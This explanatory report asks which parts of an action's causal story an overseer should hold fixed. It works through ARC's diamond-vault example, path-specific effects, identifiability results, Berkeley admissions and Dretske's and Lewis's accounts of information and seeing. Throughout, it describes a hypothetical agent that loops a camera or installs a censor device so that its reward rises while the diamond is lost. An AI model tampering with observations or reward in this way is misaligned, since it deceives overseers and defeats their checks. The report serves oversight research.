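# Which parts of an action's causal story oversight should hold fixed

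## Background: facts, observations and causal models

An overseer is a person or system that judges an action, such as an auditor reading a company's books or a program that scores an AI system during training. Overseers seldom have direct access to the outcome that matters. They rely on a record of it, such as a photograph, a log file or a test result, and an action can improve the record without improving the outcome. Researchers in AI safety, statistics and philosophy have looked for ways to credit an action only for its effect on the outcome. Many of their proposals involve modelling how the action leads to the judgement, holding one part of that model fixed, and working out how much good the action would still appear to do.

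Working from a record is common and often harmless. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The right amount depends on physical activity, which the program cannot measure, so it uses the step count from a fitness tracker. This works well as long as the count depends mainly on walking. The count becomes unreliable when someone has a reason to raise it and a way to do so without walking.

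### The diamond in the vault

The best-known example of the problem comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting an AI system to report what it knows about facts its users cannot see. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a diamond lies in a vault full of cameras, and a machine-learning model predicts very well what the cameras will record over the next hour. The task is to distinguish cases where the model predicts that the diamond will stay from cases where it predicts that someone will tamper with the cameras so that the diamond only appears to stay.

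A small version with one camera and five variables is enough to work with:

- A is the agent's plan for the night: do nothing, guard the vault, or loop the camera so that it replays old footage.
- D is 1 if the diamond is still in the vault in the morning, and 0 if it is gone.
- K is the condition of the camera, working or looped.
- O is 1 if the morning image shows a diamond, and 0 if it does not.
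- R is the reward that the overseer gives the agent: 1 for an image with a diamond, 0 for an image without one.

Suppose the diamond stays with probability 0.6 if the agent does nothing and 0.9 if the agent guards it. Looping the camera deters no thieves, so the probability under that plan is also 0.6. The camera shows whether the diamond is there unless it is looped, in which case it always shows a diamond.

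| Plan | Probability that the diamond stays | Camera | Probability that the image shows a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.6 | working | 0.6 |
| Guard | 0.9 | working | 0.9 |
| Loop the camera | 0.6 | looped | 1.0 |

Since the reward is 1 exactly when the image shows a diamond, the last column is also the expected reward. An agent that picks the plan with the highest expected reward will loop the camera. On four nights in ten, the overseer will then reward the agent for an image of a diamond that is gone. Guarding would have served the overseer better, but its expected reward is lower.

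### Equations and chance

We can describe the vault with a causal model, which is a set of variables and an equation for each that gives its value from its direct causes and chance. If we draw an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, the arrows run from A to D and K, from D and K to O, and from O to R. No arrow runs from D to R, because the overseer can base the reward only on the image, not on the diamond itself.

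The arrows leave open how each variable depends on its causes, and the structural equations supply this. Three of them are simple:

- K = looped if A = loop, and K = working otherwise.
- O = D if K = working, and O = 1 if K = looped.
- R = O.

The equation for D also needs a random variable, because the same plan can have different outcomes on different nights. Let ε be who turns up: nobody (probability 0.6), a clumsy thief (0.3) or an expert thief (0.1). The diamond stays if nobody comes, or if the clumsy thief comes while the agent is on guard. The expert always gets it. The probability that the diamond stays is therefore 0.6 without a guard and 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 with one, as in the table.

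The variable ε is a chance term. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in defining a structural causal model by its chance terms (which it calls exogenous variables), the variables that the model explains, one function for each explained variable, and a probability distribution over the chance terms, which must be independent of one another. All the randomness comes from the chance terms. Once their values and the agent's plan are settled, every other variable can be calculated, which is why one can ask about a single night and not just about averages over many.

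A model also leaves things out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a model of a gas grill. Its equations relate the knob, the igniter, the flame and the meat, but leave out oxygen. They presuppose that there is enough of it and fail when there is not. The vault model presupposes, among other things, that nobody owns a convincing glass replica. If a thief swaps one in, a working camera shows a diamond when there is none, which the equation for O rules out.

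Whether A is a direct cause of K depends on which variables the modeller chose. If the agent loops the camera by splicing a cable, the modeller could add the cable as a variable between A and K, and A would no longer be a direct cause of K. The choice of variables also limits what an overseer can hold fixed, because the overseer can fix only the parts of the story that the model represents.

### Seeing, intervening and asking what would have happened

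Suppose the agent does nothing all night and the camera works. If the overseer sees a diamond in the image in the morning, the diamond is there, so P(D = 1 | O = 1) = 1. Suppose instead that a prankster tapes a photograph of the diamond over the overseer's screen. The image again shows a diamond, but the probability that the real one is in the vault is still 0.6, as it was before anyone looked.

Taping up the photograph is an intervention. An intervention sets a variable's value by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves the rest of the system alone. In the model, this means replacing the variable's equation with a constant. Pearl writes this with the do-operator, so the prank is do(O = 1), and P(D = 1 | do(O = 1)) = 0.6. Changes spread forward along the arrows and never backward. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a gas grill, pouring in kerosene and lighting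 it changes the flame and how well the meat cooks, but not the gas level, which still depends on the knob.

Most of what goes wrong in the vault comes from the difference between seeing a good image and setting one. A good image is evidence of a diamond because diamonds ordinarily cause good images. An agent that loops the camera breaks that connection, so an overseer who knows this should learn nothing from the image and should keep the probability of a diamond at 0.6.

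A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened on a particular occasion if something had been different. Suppose the agent did nothing and the morning image shows an empty vault, and we want to know whether the diamond would still be there if the agent had stood guard. We use the evidence to update the probabilities of the chance terms, replace the equation for A with the plan in question, and calculate forward. Because the vault is empty, a thief must have come. The probability that it was the clumsy thief, the only one a guard stops, is 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75. The diamond would therefore still be there with probability 0.75, lower than the 0.9 that guarding achieves on an average night. If the agent had looped the camera instead, the image would certainly have shown a diamond, but the diamond would certainly have been gone.

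Answering counterfactual questions requires a more detailed causal model than predicting the effects of interventions. In a different vault, one random draw might determine whether an unguarded diamond stays (probability 0.6), and a separate, independent draw whether a guarded one does (0.9). Trying each plan on a thousand nights would give the same frequencies as in the first vault. But if the diamond was left unguarded and is gone in the morning, the probability that it would have stayed under guard is 0.9 in this vault, compared with 0.75 in the first. The overseer can't distinguish the two vaults by trying the plans, because no night is both guarded and unguarded, so it has to know something about how theft works.

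### Agents, policies and rewards

In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses actions to make some quantity high. The term does not imply that the system has a mind. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, the quantity is the total reward the agent collects. The agent chooses by a rule called a policy, which assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to whatever information the agent has at the time. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected reward.

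Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the observed reward, which the agent receives, from the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers had in mind. In the vault, the observed reward is O. If the overseer wants only to keep the diamond safe, the intended reward is D. The two have the same expected value for doing nothing (0.6) and for guarding (0.9). They differ only for looping, where O's expected value is 1.0 and D's is 0.6. An overseer who had watched the agent only do nothing and guard for a year would have found the camera perfectly accurate.

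Researchers analyse such cases with a causal influence diagram, a causal graph whose nodes are sorted into three types. Decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, utility nodes for what it tries to maximise, and chance nodes for everything else. In the vault, A is the decision, R is the utility, and D, K and O are chance nodes. A decision node has no equation until someone supplies a policy. Arrows into it show what the agent knows when it chooses. No arrows enter A because the agent makes its plan before the night begins, so its policy is just a choice among three plans.

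Causal diagrams can also describe what the overseer knows. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls a variable observable at a decision if an arrow runs directly from it to that decision, and latent otherwise. Such diagrams usually leave the evaluator implicit, although it too observes some variables and has to guess at others, so the paper adds a node for the evaluator's feedback. In the vault example, the overseer observes O, while D and K are latent. Whether a variable is latent depends on the observer and the date. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred it from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and became observable for Johann Galle in September 1846, when he found it with a telescope. An observer can also have access to data without understanding it. The same paper describes a drone that streams its laser-ranging data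 to a human operator, who receives every data point but can't interpret them, while the drone's software may estimate shapes and distances well.

An observation process (everything between a fact and the overseer's record of it) can also fail without anyone interfering with it. Friedl and colleagues imagine an AI system that answers questions about the weather using a station's reports. The station's wind gauge then jams and shows "no wind" from then on. If the system's answers are checked against a different station, a capable system that learns of the fault will stop repeating the report and estimate the wind from the other measurements. If they are checked against the jammed gauge, "no wind" will still score best, even in a gale.

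A mediator is a variable that lies on a causal path between an action and an outcome. In the vault, D, K and O are the mediators between the plan and the reward. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with a single decision allows an incentive to influence a variable, as a means to higher utility, exactly when the variable is a mediator between the decision and the utility. They call this an instrumental control incentive, and a missing path rules it out. The diagram of the vault therefore allows an incentive to protect the diamond and an incentive to interfere with the camera, but it doesn't determine which of them will drive the agent. If the overseer seals the camera in a box that the agent cannot open, then K = working whatever the plan. The diagram can keep the same arrows, with an equation for K that ignores A, but the expected rewards become 0.6, 0.9 and 0.6, and the agent guards.

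### Three things an overseer might hold fixed

In this report, holding the camera fixed means calculating an action's effect as if a chosen variable kept a stated value, whatever the action really does to it. This changes only the calculation, whereas sealing the camera changes the world. The baseline is the default action, policy or state that supplies the stated value. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) train agents to have no incentive to control some delicate part of the world, and they stress that this differs from training agents to keep that part constant. An agent scored with the camera held fixed gains nothing by looping the camera's footage, but it may still knock the camera over while chasing a thief. Their method uses path-specific effects, the parts of an action's effect that travel along some causal paths and not others.

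Proposals differ over what to fix, and there are three main candidates:

- **The observation process** is whatever turns the fact into the record, so an overseer who fixes it asks what the image would have shown if the camera had gone on working normally.
- **The standard of evaluation** is whatever turns the record into a verdict, such as the reward function or the overseer's own judgement, and fixing it denies the agent any credit for rewriting the rule or winning the judge over, even where every image is accurate.
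- **The usual mechanism** is the whole route by which good readings normally come about, and an overseer who holds to it accepts a good image only if it arose in that way, without having to list in advance what might go wrong.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with a reward function's inputs from tampering with the function itself. An agent tampers with the inputs if it tapes pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, and with the function if it edits the program that counts the diamonds. Even a perfect camera would not prevent the second kind of tampering.

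The replica shows why someone might want to hold the usual mechanism fixed as well. In ARC's version, a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. Nobody has touched the camera or the scoring rule, so fixing either one at its normal value leaves the image as good as before. The picture ordinarily stays the same from frame to frame because light keeps reflecting off the same stable object, but here it stays the same because the robber studied the diamond and built something that looks like it. An overseer can use this difference without having thought of replicas, but needs a set of past cases in which the diamond looked safe and really was, and a way of finding out why the images in those cases came out as they did.

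## Effects along some causal paths and not others

A plan can improve the morning image through the diamond or through the camera. An overseer who wants to reward only the improvement that comes through the diamond has to divide the plan's effect on the image between the two paths. Statisticians have faced the same problem in medicine, where a drug may act on a disease directly and also through its side effects. They have several definitions of a partial effect, which differ in which variables they hold fixed and at what values.

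### Total, controlled and natural effects

Let a be the plan in question and a₀ the baseline, which here is doing nothing. Write O(a) for what the image would show on a given night under plan a, and O(a, k) for what it would show if, in addition, somebody set the camera to condition k. E stands for the average over nights. The total effect of the plan on the image is

TE = E[O(a)] − E[O(a₀)].

For looping the camera this is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, and for guarding it is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. An overseer can measure both by trying each plan on enough nights.

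The controlled direct effect sets the mediator to the same chosen value under both plans:

CDE(k) = E[O(a, k)] − E[O(a₀, k)].

"Direct" means only that the effect doesn't pass through this mediator. It may still pass through other variables, such as the diamond. With the camera set to working, guarding has a controlled direct effect of 0.3 and looping has none. With the camera set to looped, the image always shows a diamond, so every plan, including guarding, has a controlled direct effect of 0. The chosen value matters in the vault because the camera's condition determines whether the diamond affects the image at all. It would make no difference in a linear model, where influences add up.

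The natural direct effect lets the mediator keep, on each occasion, the value it would have had under the baseline:

NDE = E[O(a, K(a₀))] − E[O(a₀)].

The term O(a, K(a₀)) is a nested counterfactual, meaning one counterfactual inside another. To evaluate it for a particular night, we first work out what condition the camera would have been in if the agent had done nothing. We then work out what the image would be if the agent followed plan a but the camera were in that condition anyway. An idle agent always leaves the camera working, so the natural direct effects in the vault are the same as the controlled direct effects with a working camera, which are 0 for looping and 0.3 for guarding.

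The two definitions give different results when the mediator's baseline value is not the one the overseer would have chosen. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl 2013, first published in 2001) describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, which works only in combination with aspirin. If we fix the aspirin at a full dose, the drug has a controlled direct effect. If we hold it at what the patient takes when untreated, which is none, the drug has no natural direct effect. Which effect is useful depends on the decision. A doctor deciding whether to encourage aspirin during treatment needs the controlled effects with and without aspirin. A manufacturer who plans to remove the headaches that the drug causes needs the natural effect, because patients will go on taking aspirin in varying amounts for other reasons. Using the natural effect is risky for an overseer because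 it keeps the mediator in its baseline condition, even if the mediator is a camera that was already faulty. With the controlled effect, the overseer avoids this risk by choosing the mediator's value.

There is also a natural indirect effect, which keeps the plan at its baseline and changes only the mediator:

NIE = E[O(a₀, K(a))] − E[O(a₀)].

The natural indirect effect is 0.4 for looping and 0 for guarding. For each of these plans, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, but this isn't true of every plan. If the agent both guards the vault and loops the camera, the total effect is 0.4, because the image is always good. The natural direct effect is 0.3 and the natural indirect effect is 0.4, which add up to 0.7. The extra 0.3 comes from the nights with a clumsy thief, when either the guard or the loop would have been enough for a good image, so both effects count those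 nights. An overseer therefore can't find the honest part of an effect by subtracting the dishonest part from the total. For the combined plan, that would give 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, although the guarding saves the diamond on three nights in ten.

### Choosing arrows instead of variables

In a larger graph, holding a whole variable fixed may be too crude, because the same variable can lie on a path that should count and on one that should not. Pearl's general definition therefore works on the arrows. The calculation goes as follows:

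1. Choose the arrows along which the effect is to count.
2. Work out the value that every variable would have under the baseline, with the chance terms as they are on the occasion in question.
3. In each equation, replace every input that arrives along an uncounted arrow with its baseline value. If V = f(P, Q, ε), and only the arrow from P to V counts, the new equation is V = f(P, Q(a₀), ε).
4. Calculate the outcome in the altered model under plan a and under a₀. The difference is the path-specific effect.

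In the vault example, we count the arrows from A to D and from D to O. We don't count the arrow from the camera's condition to the image, so step 3 replaces the camera's condition with K(a₀), which is "working", and the equation for the image becomes O = D.

| Plan | Total effect on the image | Effect through the diamond only |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Loop the camera | 0.4 | 0 |
| Guard and loop | 0.4 | 0.3 |

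The ranking of guarding and looping reverses, which is the point of training agents on such effects, as Farquhar and colleagues do. But the combined plan ties with guarding, because the score removes the reward for looping and does not penalize it.

### When experiments can settle the answer

These effects can be calculated from the equations, but an overseer more often has a graph and some data. An effect is identifiable from experiments if any two models that have the same graph and give the same results for every possible experiment also give the same value for the effect. Otherwise, no amount of experimental data can determine that value without further assumptions.

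The natural direct effect is identifiable in simple cases. If the chance terms are independent and the graph contains just an action, a mediator and an outcome, Pearl shows that

NDE = Σₖ CDE(k) × P(K(a₀) = k).

This is an average of the controlled direct effects, weighted by how often the mediator takes each value under the baseline. Ordinary records are enough to estimate it if they include every combination of action and mediator. In the vault they would not be enough, because on no ordinary night does the agent loop the footage while the camera is working. To observe that combination, somebody would have to let the agent loop the footage and then restore the live feed.

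Pearl left open which path-specific effects are identifiable in general. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) answered this question in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*. We can illustrate their answer by adding a lamp, W, outside the vault. Suppose a plan affects whether the lamp is lit overnight. Thieves stay away when it is lit and take the diamond when it is not. When lit, the lamp also casts a glare on the lens that looks just like a diamond in the image.

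```
A → W → D → O
    W → K → O
```

The overseer wants to count the path through the diamond (D) and leave out the path through the camera (K). The calculation therefore has the thieves respond to the lamp as it is under the plan, and the camera respond to the lamp as it would have been under the baseline. This requires knowing how the lamp's two states are related on the same night, which experiments can't reveal, just as they can't for the guarded and unguarded vault.

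Here are two vaults that every experiment would find identical. In both, there are three equally common types of night.

| Type of night | Lamp if the agent does nothing | Lamp under the plan, vault one | Lamp under the plan, vault two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lit | dark | lit |
| 2 | dark | lit | lit |
| 3 | dark | lit | dark |

In both vaults, the lamp burns on a third of nights by default and on two thirds under the plan, so the total effect on the image is 1/3. To find the effect through the diamond only, we use the altered model, which gives a good image whenever the lamp is lit in at least one of the two relevant columns. This happens every night in vault one, so the path-specific effect is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. In vault two it happens on two thirds of nights, so the effect is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

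Avin and colleagues prove the general result with a pair of models much like these. A path-specific effect is not identifiable from experiments if the action reaches some other variable W along a counted path, and W reaches the outcome along both a counted path and an uncounted one. If there is no such variable and the chance terms are independent, the effect is identifiable. They call W a "recanting witness" because the calculation requires it to have one value on one path and a different value on the other, like a witness who changes their story. Farquhar and colleagues reverse the condition when they summarize this theorem, stating that the effect is unidentifiable when there is no such variable. Their conclusion about their own graph is still correct, because they point out a variable that meets the original condition.

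For natural direct and indirect effects, *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) gives the condition in more familiar statistical terms, requiring that the treatment not affect any common cause of the mediator and the outcome. The original vault meets this condition because, although the action affects both the diamond and the camera, the diamond affects the image only along a counted path and the camera affects it only along an uncounted one.

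Small differences in a causal graph can determine whether experiments can measure an effect along some paths and not others. In Avin and colleagues' model of the AIDS drug AZT, the drug can cause pneumonia, which patients treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which they treat with painkillers. Experiments can measure AZT's effect on survival with painkiller use kept as it would be without AZT, because headaches affect survival only through the painkillers. Experiments can't measure the effect with antibiotic use held fixed in the same way, because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics.

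Stronger assumptions can make some of these effects identifiable. Avin and colleagues mention linear models as one exception, and Robins and Richardson (2010) add others in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*. For instance, one can assume that the values of W under the two actions are independent, or that one determines the other. These two assumptions lead to different formulas, and the data give no grounds for preferring either, so Robins and Richardson advise against adopting one merely to get a number.

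### Worlds that nobody can observe together

Robins and Richardson also have a more basic objection that applies even to the simple graph with one mediator. The nested counterfactual O(a, K(a₀)) combines the outcome when the agent follows the plan with the state the camera would be in if the agent did nothing. Pearl's formula is correct only if K(a₀) is independent of O(a, k), which models with independent chance terms assume. No experiment on the action, the mediator and the outcome can test this independence, because it would require running the same night twice. For a critic who holds that scientific claims must be refutable, this is a serious defect.

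*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) gives an example where the assumption fails even though experiments show no sign of trouble. In an imaginary trial, participants are randomly assigned to receive or not receive ivermectin, a drug for river blindness. The drug can damage sight by provoking an immune reaction, so participants also have access to a clinic that treats the reaction. People outside the trial decide whether to buy ivermectin from local shops, and they have no clinic. The natural direct effect of being in the trial is then the benefit of having the clinic if each person took or didn't take ivermectin as they would have outside the trial.

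Some people are more willing than others to accept any treatment they are offered. Outside the trial, this willingness affects who takes ivermectin but can't affect sight in any other way, because there is no clinic to visit. Inside the trial, it affects who visits the clinic but not who takes ivermectin. Neither setting on its own has a hidden common cause of taking the drug and losing sight. An experiment that assigned both clinic access and ivermectin at random would not reveal a problem. But the people who would choose ivermectin outside the trial are also those who would use the clinic most inside it. The formula leaves out this connection, so it gives the wrong answer.

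Without the independence assumption, experiments yield only a range for the effect, and the range can be too wide to be useful. Suppose a mediator is on in half the baseline cases, and the outcome under the new action is good half the time whether the mediator is on or off. The formula gives 0.5 for the average of the nested counterfactual, but the bounds that Robins and colleagues derive run from 0 to 1.

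The objection has little force for the original vault. An idle agent leaves the camera working every night, so K(a₀) is constant and therefore independent of every variable. The bounds shrink to a single value, and the natural effect equals a controlled effect that an experiment can measure. The objection has more force when the baseline value varies from case to case in ways the overseer can't see, as it would if the mediator were a person's opinion.

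Robins and Richardson also keep the natural direct effect without comparing two worlds, by splitting the action into parts. Their example is smoking, which causes heart attacks partly by raising blood pressure. The natural direct effect of smoking is its effect with blood pressure kept as it would be in a non-smoker. Suppose that nicotine harms the heart only by raising blood pressure, and that the other ingredients do their damage without affecting blood pressure. Then the natural direct effect is the effect of smoking nicotine-free cigarettes compared with not smoking, which is a comparison someone could arrange. If blood pressure and heart attacks also have no hidden common cause, data from people who either smoke ordinary cigarettes or have quit are enough to predict this effect, and the prediction is the same as Pearl's.

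Splitting the action into parts makes the claim testable. Once nicotine-free cigarettes exist, researchers can test the prediction in a trial with four groups, who receive the nicotine, the other ingredients, both or neither. Robins and colleagues prove that, if the graph has no hidden variables, the two groups already observed determine the results in the other two exactly when no variable depends directly on both parts of the action. They point out that this condition matches the rule about recanting witnesses.

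An overseer can sometimes split an agent's plan in the same way, into what the agent does at the vault door and what it does to the camera cable. The overseer can then measure the effect through the diamond by locking the cable away and letting the agent carry out the rest of the plan, without nesting one counterfactual inside another. The lamp is harder to separate this way, because the same light reaches both the thieves and the lens. A hood over the lens would block too much, since it would also keep out light from a lamp that would have been on anyway.

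Robins and Richardson describe a medical case with a similar difficulty. They imagine that nicotine itself acts both on cells in the neck that control blood pressure and on the arteries of the heart, and that the body makes some nicotine of its own. A microscopic cage around the neck cells would keep out the body's nicotine as well as the smoker's, so they have to imagine nicotine with a chemical tag and a cage that catches only tagged molecules. They accept that a critic could call the effect meaningless if no such intervention is possible. The exercise is still useful because trying to describe an action's separate parts shows how far a path-specific effect is from anything someone could do.

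### Which paths are legitimate

Everything so far assumes we have decided which paths to count. That decision looks obvious in the vault example. Discrimination law has much harder cases, and lawyers and statisticians have argued for decades about which paths to count in them.

In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. Peter Bickel and colleagues compared the figures by department in 1975 and found no general pattern of bias against women. Four of the six largest departments admitted women at a higher rate than men. Women had applied in larger numbers to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. A causal graph of this case has two paths from sex to admission, one direct and one through the choice of department.

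Pearl's formula gives a rough size for the effect along each path if we assume that nothing else influences both the choice of department and the admission decision, although where an applicant lives might. In the six largest departments, with men as the baseline, the natural direct effect of being a woman is about 8 percentage points *in favour* of admission, and the natural indirect effect, through choice of department, is about 13 points against. With women as the baseline, the direct effect almost disappears, because the biggest advantage for women was in a department that admitted 82% of them and 62% of men, but to which only 108 women applied, compared with 825 men. Whether we find that the committees favoured one sex therefore depends on whose choice of departments we hold fixed.

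Whichever baseline we choose, we can't tell from the numbers whether the path through choice of department is innocent. Bickel and colleagues traced it to socialisation and schooling earlier in life, and did not blame the admissions committees. But a department might have put women off with hostile advertising or a reputation for treating them badly. Many people would then count the path as discrimination by the university, though the graph and the figures could be exactly the same. If the university had underfunded departments because they attracted women, the graph would not contain the variable that mattered.

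Courts have differed on which causal paths count as discrimination. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, a federal appeals court asked in 1996 whether the employer would have acted the same had the employee been of a different race and "everything else had been the same". Pearl reads this as a description of the natural direct effect, with the applicant's qualifications held at their baseline. However, the ruling carries little weight as precedent, and the US Supreme Court had already ruled against an indirect path in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required a high school diploma for its better jobs. This requirement excluded Black applicants more often than white ones, and the court held that business necessity did not justify it. The causal graph has the same shape as Berkeley's, with education in place of department, but in *Griggs* the effect through education, the mediator, was the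 violation.

Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019) argues that calling some causal effects of race permissible already takes a position on what discrimination is. It also reports the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann's objection to drawing the causal graph at all. Researchers often test for discrimination by sending employers identical résumés under names such as Greg and Jamal, and treat any difference in the replies as the direct effect of race. Kohler-Hausmann argues that if race partly consists of unequal schooling, work and treatment, it makes no sense to draw it as a separate node that causes those things, or to ask what it does once they are held equal. On this view, choosing the variables is already a normative choice, made before anyone selects a path.

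An overseer has to make the same kind of choice. The arrows from A to K to O don't show whether an agent using that path is cheating. An agent that wipes dust off the lens and one that loops the footage both act along it, so a score that counts only the path through the diamond gives neither of them any credit.

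## Seeing and acting in the right way: philosophical accounts

Wiping dust off the lens makes the image follow the diamond more closely, while looping the footage stops the image from following it. Philosophers have tried to describe this kind of difference in two older debates, about what it takes to see something and what it takes to do something intentionally. Both debates involve cases where the expected cause produces the expected effect, but in the wrong way.

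### What a reading takes for granted

A driver can learn from a gauge that there is still fuel in the tank. The philosopher Fred Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a summary of his 1981 book, explains this with a definition of the information that a signal carries. A signal r carries the information that a source s has the property F if and only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, although P(s is F | k) < 1.

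Here k is what the receiver already knows about the source. The connection must also rest on a lawful regularity, not coincidence. A thermometer that reads 72°F carries information about the room it hangs in, because it would not read 72°F if the room were colder. It carries no information about a room in another house, even if that room happens to be just as warm.

A working camera in the vault meets Dretske's condition, and a looped one does not.

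Dretske had reasons for requiring certainty. If a probability of 0.9 were enough, an image could carry the information that the diamond is in the vault and the information that the door is shut, each with probability 0.91, without carrying the information that both are true. Information could also be lost in copying. If a copy makes it 0.91 probable that the original was a certain way, and the original makes a fact 0.91 probable, the copy may leave the fact less than 0.9 probable, even though each step met the threshold. There is also no obvious place to put a lower threshold. Someone who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know that it is red.

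No real instrument seems to reach this standard. The spring in a meter could weaken, the resistance of its leads could change, or a prankster could interfere. Dretske replies that we can measure how one thing varies with another only if we treat some conditions, which he calls channel conditions, as fixed. When a doorbell rings, the source is the button and the channel includes the wiring. The sound carries the information that somebody is pressing the button, but no information about the wiring, which we treat as fixed.

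Possible failures of the channel are what epistemologists call irrelevant alternatives, and Dretske sets their probability at zero. He compares this to calling a refrigerator empty without counting the dust and molecules inside. But a relevant alternative matters, however improbable it is. For example, nobody can learn by sight that Jimmy has come home if it might be his twin brother Johnny, even if Johnny rarely comes home at that hour.

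Dretske admits that there is "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element" in deciding what is stable enough to belong to the channel. Kistler argues in *Source and Channel in the informational theory of mental content* (2000) that both the source and the channel depend on what the receiver already knows and needs to find out. In the vault example, an overseer at a desk uses the image to learn about the diamond and takes the camera for granted. A technician who has just found the vault empty, and then sees a diamond on the screen, learns from the same image that somebody has looped the camera, so the camera is the source for the technician.

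This dependence on the receiver is a problem for anyone who, like Dretske, wants to define information without mentioning minds. It is less of a problem for an overseer, who knows what the image is for. But the overseer can treat the camera as a channel condition only if it stays the same whatever the agent does. If the agent can loop the footage, the camera is a variable.

Other critics think that Dretske should have given up certainty. Scarantino (2015), in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, grants that sound wiring and the absence of a demon that presses the button are channel conditions. But children sometimes ring a doorbell and run away, and this is too common to dismiss, so the ring never makes it certain that a visitor is at the door. Suppes (1983), in *Probability and information*, makes the same point about Geiger counters, which miss some particles and give some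 false alarms in any complicated experiment. He thinks it would be absurd to conclude that such experiments convey no information. He also accepts that information decays as people pass it along, which Dretske wanted to avoid.

Scarantino proposes instead that a signal carries information about a fact whenever it changes the fact's probability. The amount of information is the base-2 logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. Suppose the overseer thinks there is one chance in ten that the agent looped the camera, and that otherwise the agent did nothing. A good image then has probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.64, and it raises the probability that the diamond is there from 0.6 to 0.6 / 0.64, or about 0.94. The image therefore carries 0.64 bits of information, compared with 0.74 bits if the camera is certainly working and none if it is certainly looped. On Dretske's definition,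 the image carries the information that the diamond is there only if the overseer may ignore the one chance in ten.

The graded measure is more useful to an overseer who has to accept some risk. But the overseer still has to judge how likely the agent is to loop the camera. An agent that gains from looping is much more likely to do it than a camera is to fail by accident.

### When a matching experience is not seeing

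In 1961, the philosopher Paul Grice proposed a causal theory of perception, in which a person perceives an object if the object helps to cause the person's sense impression in the right kind of way. Grice identified the right kind of way by example. In the passage quoted in *Objects, Seeing, and Object-Seeing*, his example is the way a hand in good light makes it look as if there is a hand. For the details, Grice wrote, "one must have recourse to the specialist".

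David Lewis (1980), in *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, tests the theory on people whose experience matches the scene before them and is caused by it, but who still do not see it. One man is looking at a wizard casting a spell. The spell makes the man hallucinate at random, and by chance he hallucinates a wizard casting a spell. Another man is blind and wears a light meter on his head. Whenever the scene is bright enough, the meter switches on electrodes in his brain that give him an experience of a landscape, always the same one. One day he happens to be facing a landscape that matches it.

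These people lack the process by which eyes normally work, so an advocate of Grice's theory could say that seeing requires the standard process. Lewis objects that this also rules out people who do see. A good enough prosthetic eye, with a camera, a computer and electrodes, would let blind people see by a nonstandard process. One could widen the standard to include the prosthetic eye, but Lewis thinks we would know which processes to include only because we already knew which ones allow people to see.

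Lewis also rejects the idea that seeing requires a process that usually gets things right. If a prosthetic eye with a loose wire works for only a moment, its owner sees in that moment. A lucky hallucination could match the scene for years without becoming sight. He holds that whether someone sees depends on what would have happened if the scene had been different.

His condition requires a large class of alternative scenes, divided into many subclasses. Any scene in the class would cause an experience that closely matches it, and scenes from different subclasses would cause different experiences. The light meter doesn't satisfy this, because a bright street would have produced the same experience of a landscape. The condition allows for exceptions, so a person still sees a garden even if a laser beam in it would have blinded them at once. It can also be met to different degrees, so there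 is no sharp line between poor sight and none.

Seeing requires the experience to depend on the scene. Lewis imagines a computer that reads a man's brain, predicts what he is about to hallucinate, and projects it on a screen in front of him. His experience always matches the screen, but he does not see the screen because it doesn't cause his experience. Earlier states of his brain cause both the experience and what is on the screen.

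On nights when the diamond stays in place, an overseer watching looped camera footage is in the same position as the man with the light meter. The image is accurate, but it would have looked the same if the diamond were gone.

Lewis's condition helps less against a glass replica, which looks like the real diamond even to a working camera. Lewis allows for this, because no eye can discriminate between all scenes. An experience that fits two scenes equally well is only about what they have in common, which here is that something in the vault looks like a diamond. The overseer therefore needs to know whether the camera can register the difference that matters.

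### The censor who never has to act

Lewis found one of his own cases hard. A person's eyes work perfectly, and the scene causes a matching experience through them in the normal way. But a censor is standing by, ready to produce exactly the same experience if the scene were any different. Because the scene already causes that experience, the censor does nothing.

To build the same case in the vault, suppose an agent that does nothing else installs a device that loops the camera as soon as the diamond leaves its place. On six nights in ten nobody comes, the device stays off, and light from the real diamond produces the image. The causal model now has an arrow from D, the diamond, to K, the camera's condition. On such a night, if we let the camera respond as it really would, removing the diamond doesn't change the image. But if we hold the camera at "working", its actual condition that night,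 removing the diamond makes the image show an empty vault. So the image depends on the diamond only if we hold the camera's condition fixed.

Lewis refuses to hold the censor's idleness fixed. He argues that the idleness is one of the causes of the experience and would not have lasted if the scene had changed. Because the person cannot discriminate by sight, he concludes that the match between the experience and the scene is luck and that the person does not see.

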